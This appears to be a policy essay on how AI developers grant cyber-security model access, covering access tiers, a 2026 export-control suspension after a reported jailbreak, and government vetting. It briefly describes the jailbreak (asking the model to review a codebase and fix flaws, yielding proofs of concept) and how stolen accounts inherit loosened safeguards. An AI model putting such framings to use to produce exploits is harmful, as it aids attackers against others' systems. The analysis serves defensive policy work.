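In October, Anthropic (2026) added OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Projects must opt in, which should spare maintainers who cannot handle more reports. Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

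A skilled penetration tester who runs a one-person business and has no recognised credential is worse off than the volunteer. They cannot get Red Team Access, so they cannot use Claude for much of the work the tier is meant to support. They would probably turn to an open-weight model, whose use no developer monitors.

Hospitals should qualify for Defense Access, but approval alone may do little for them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that many critical defenders lack the money and expertise to use a model to protect their systems. They say running Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models. Hospitals also have systems that must run all day, so installing every patch would disrupt care. They need help deciding which flaws are urgent and what to do about those they cannot patch, but the access programmes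 have concentrated on finding flaws.

Both companies try to reach such organisations through their suppliers. Anthropic works with security firms, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was letting companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Accenture build its cyber models into their products and services. A hospital can then benefit without running an agent itself, but only if it can afford the supplier. Anthropic's new Critical Infrastructure Defense Program also sends engineers to work on site, starting with power, water, transport and government systems.

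### The same task for four users

The table compares what happens when four users try to test a published flaw. A corporate red team, a lone maintainer and a hospital want to test their own systems. A criminal has stolen an account from an approved red team and wants to attack someone else's server.

| Control | Corporate red team | Lone maintainer | Hospital | Criminal with the stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
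| Refusal training | The public model may refuse a full exploit; a model retrained for security work usually helps | The model usually helps confirm a flaw but may refuse a full exploit | The same as for the maintainer | Gets the same answers as the red team, including from a retrained model |
| Classifiers | Block exploit work until the developer approves the account | Allow source-code review on recent Claude models but block most testing before approval | Block most testing before approval, even in an emergency | Already loosened for this account |
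| Access tiers | Can get the offensive tier, after two weeks or more | Can get the defensive tier in about two days | Can get the defensive tier but may have no staff to use it | Has the red team's tier until someone notices the theft |
| Narrow interface | Too rigid for most attack exercises | Finds flaws in the project's code, with little chance to ask the model for more | Delivers alerts and fixes through a supplier's product | Cannot direct the powerful model, but may find stored reports of unpatched flaws |
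| Isolation | Contains the agent's mistakes, at the cost of some setup work | Protects the maintainer's computer if the maintainer sets it up | Protects live systems if somebody builds a separate test copy | No obstacle on the criminal's own machines |

When a developer loosens refusals and classifiers for an account, the looser limits apply to whoever controls it. If the account is stolen, the main protections left are account security and monitoring. A narrow interface gives both criminals and red teams the least access to the model. It suits hospitals best, because they want a fix and have little reason to query the model directly.

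This favours giving most defenders finished results and reserving direct access for people whose work requires it. Penetration testers who work alone remain the hard case, because they need direct access as much as corporate teams do but have fewer ways to prove it.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on June 12, an order based on the government's power to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Citizens of allied countries were not exempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House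 forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the shutdown also cut off parts of the US National Security Agency from Mythos 5.

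Anthropic wrote that the government's letter did not explain the specific danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that concerns about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly alarmed the administration.

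People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a proof of concept, which the administrator with the unpatched server needed, is also a useful starting point for an attacker.

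Amazon had found a real failure, since Fable's safeguards were supposed to block this request. The evidence that the failure was dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result because Fable is its product, but officials gave little public technical detail to support the opposite view.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models could not do defensive security research. He overstated the immediate effect, because models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained available. But the worry about precedent was reasonable, because if a developer can lose a product when its model explains a minor flaw, it has good reason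 to block more defensive work. Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

Her prediction was at least partly right, since the classifier that Anthropic trained in response also blocked more harmless coding work.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, around 100 according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Fortune (2026), so roughly half of them, including the foreign partners, were still without it. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

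Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reports. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgement also applied to the old safeguards, this jailbreak is a weaker justification for the order.

Anthropic also committed to give designated government agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for testing. Riegler and colleagues describe the reversal as conditional on work to detect security risks, collaboration on standards and reporting of malicious activity.

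Nobody has measured how much the interruption hindered defenders. In the earlier illustration, a team that fixes half its remaining flaws every three months would fix about 13% of them in 18 days, and a team that takes a year to fix half would fix about 3%. The actual loss was probably smaller, because teams could continue with other models and work through flaws they had already found.

The longer-term effect may fall mainly on defenders outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls in June, Anthropic could have kept both models available to American customers while cutting off everyone else. The government might then have faced less pressure to reverse the order.

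### Government influence on who gets access

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

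OpenAI complied on June 26 by releasing a preview to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes a stronger government role, in which the administration approved customers case by case using unclear criteria.

OpenAI followed this process but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad, among others. The company accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a wider release, which followed in July. An executive order from early June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

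The government also helps review every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Anthropic's guidance does not specify whether officials can veto an applicant.

Officials may know of threats that a private company does not, which is a good reason to consult them about such dangerous work. But a European grid operator that applies has to let a foreign government help decide whether it can use the model to test its own network, and may also have to describe sensitive systems in the application.

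In April, Axios reported that some US government agencies were using Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, did not have it. CISA received access about two months after Anthropic announced the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Who should decide

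Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and declares a commercial interest in the access rules. Ondrejka argues for wide access because the rules bind only defenders, who have to go through authorisation, procurement and audits, while attackers can use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software. Ondrejka adds that when the rules keep American tools from defenders, those defenders learn to rely on somebody else's technology.

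The Hugging Face case supports this argument for work such as reading logs and malware, where an open-weight model already gives attackers similar help. The argument is weaker for exploit development, where the restricted models had a clear lead for most of 2026. Ondrejka also accepts that verified access still carries risk, because intruders can steal credentials and an insider could misuse a self-hosted model that lacks safeguards.

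Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but few do, because the long training that gives them the skill also teaches them a professional code. It warns that AI can give the ability to people who never had that training. This supports checking an applicant's professional record, as Anthropic does. Such checks also make access harder to get for self-taught bug hunters and maintainers, who may have the ethics and the skill but not the certificates.

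Giving early access to a small group can still protect people outside it. For example, a Glasswing partner might fix a program that a hospital uses, and the hospital could then install the patch. In June, Anthropic planned to extend access to more infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, in the United States and abroad, while it worked on safeguards for a general release.

This does less for software that only one organisation uses. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite programs developed for the US government, which fall outside the work of commercial vendors and open-source projects. A hospital with its own booking system has the same problem on a smaller scale. Less capable models can still find many flaws in such software. Anthropic reports that Alberta's provincial government in Canada has used Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix vulnerabilities in its systems.

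Cisco Talos objects to outside companies making these decisions at all. It wants each security team to control its own safeguards, so that a policy change at an AI company cannot stop the team's work overnight. A team could keep using a frontier model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller, unrestricted model that it controls. Organisations in the same sector could also share the cost of running such a model, though they would have to agree on rules and might all need it during the same attack.

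Keeping a fallback model is sensible, particularly for defenders abroad who could lose access through another export order. Someone still has to check who can use the strongest hosted models, because a criminal can also claim to be a security team, and letting every customer set its own safeguards would amount to having none.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to take more of the lead. It has intelligence that developers lack, and it could negotiate agreements that guarantee important agencies and infrastructure operators access to models, including cheaper ones. These agreements would supplement the companies' programmes. The June order shows the risk of relying on government instead, since officials cut off defenders without a clear public explanation.

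Helton compares the vetting programmes with banks' checks on their customers. Banks also decide whom to serve, but US law requires them to verify identities and can hold them liable for ignoring criminal use. Anthropic sets most of its own admission rules and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. It has called for a transparent statutory process, based on technical facts, that would let the government block unsafe releases. A similar law on access could require companies and officials to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline, explain rejections and hear appeals.
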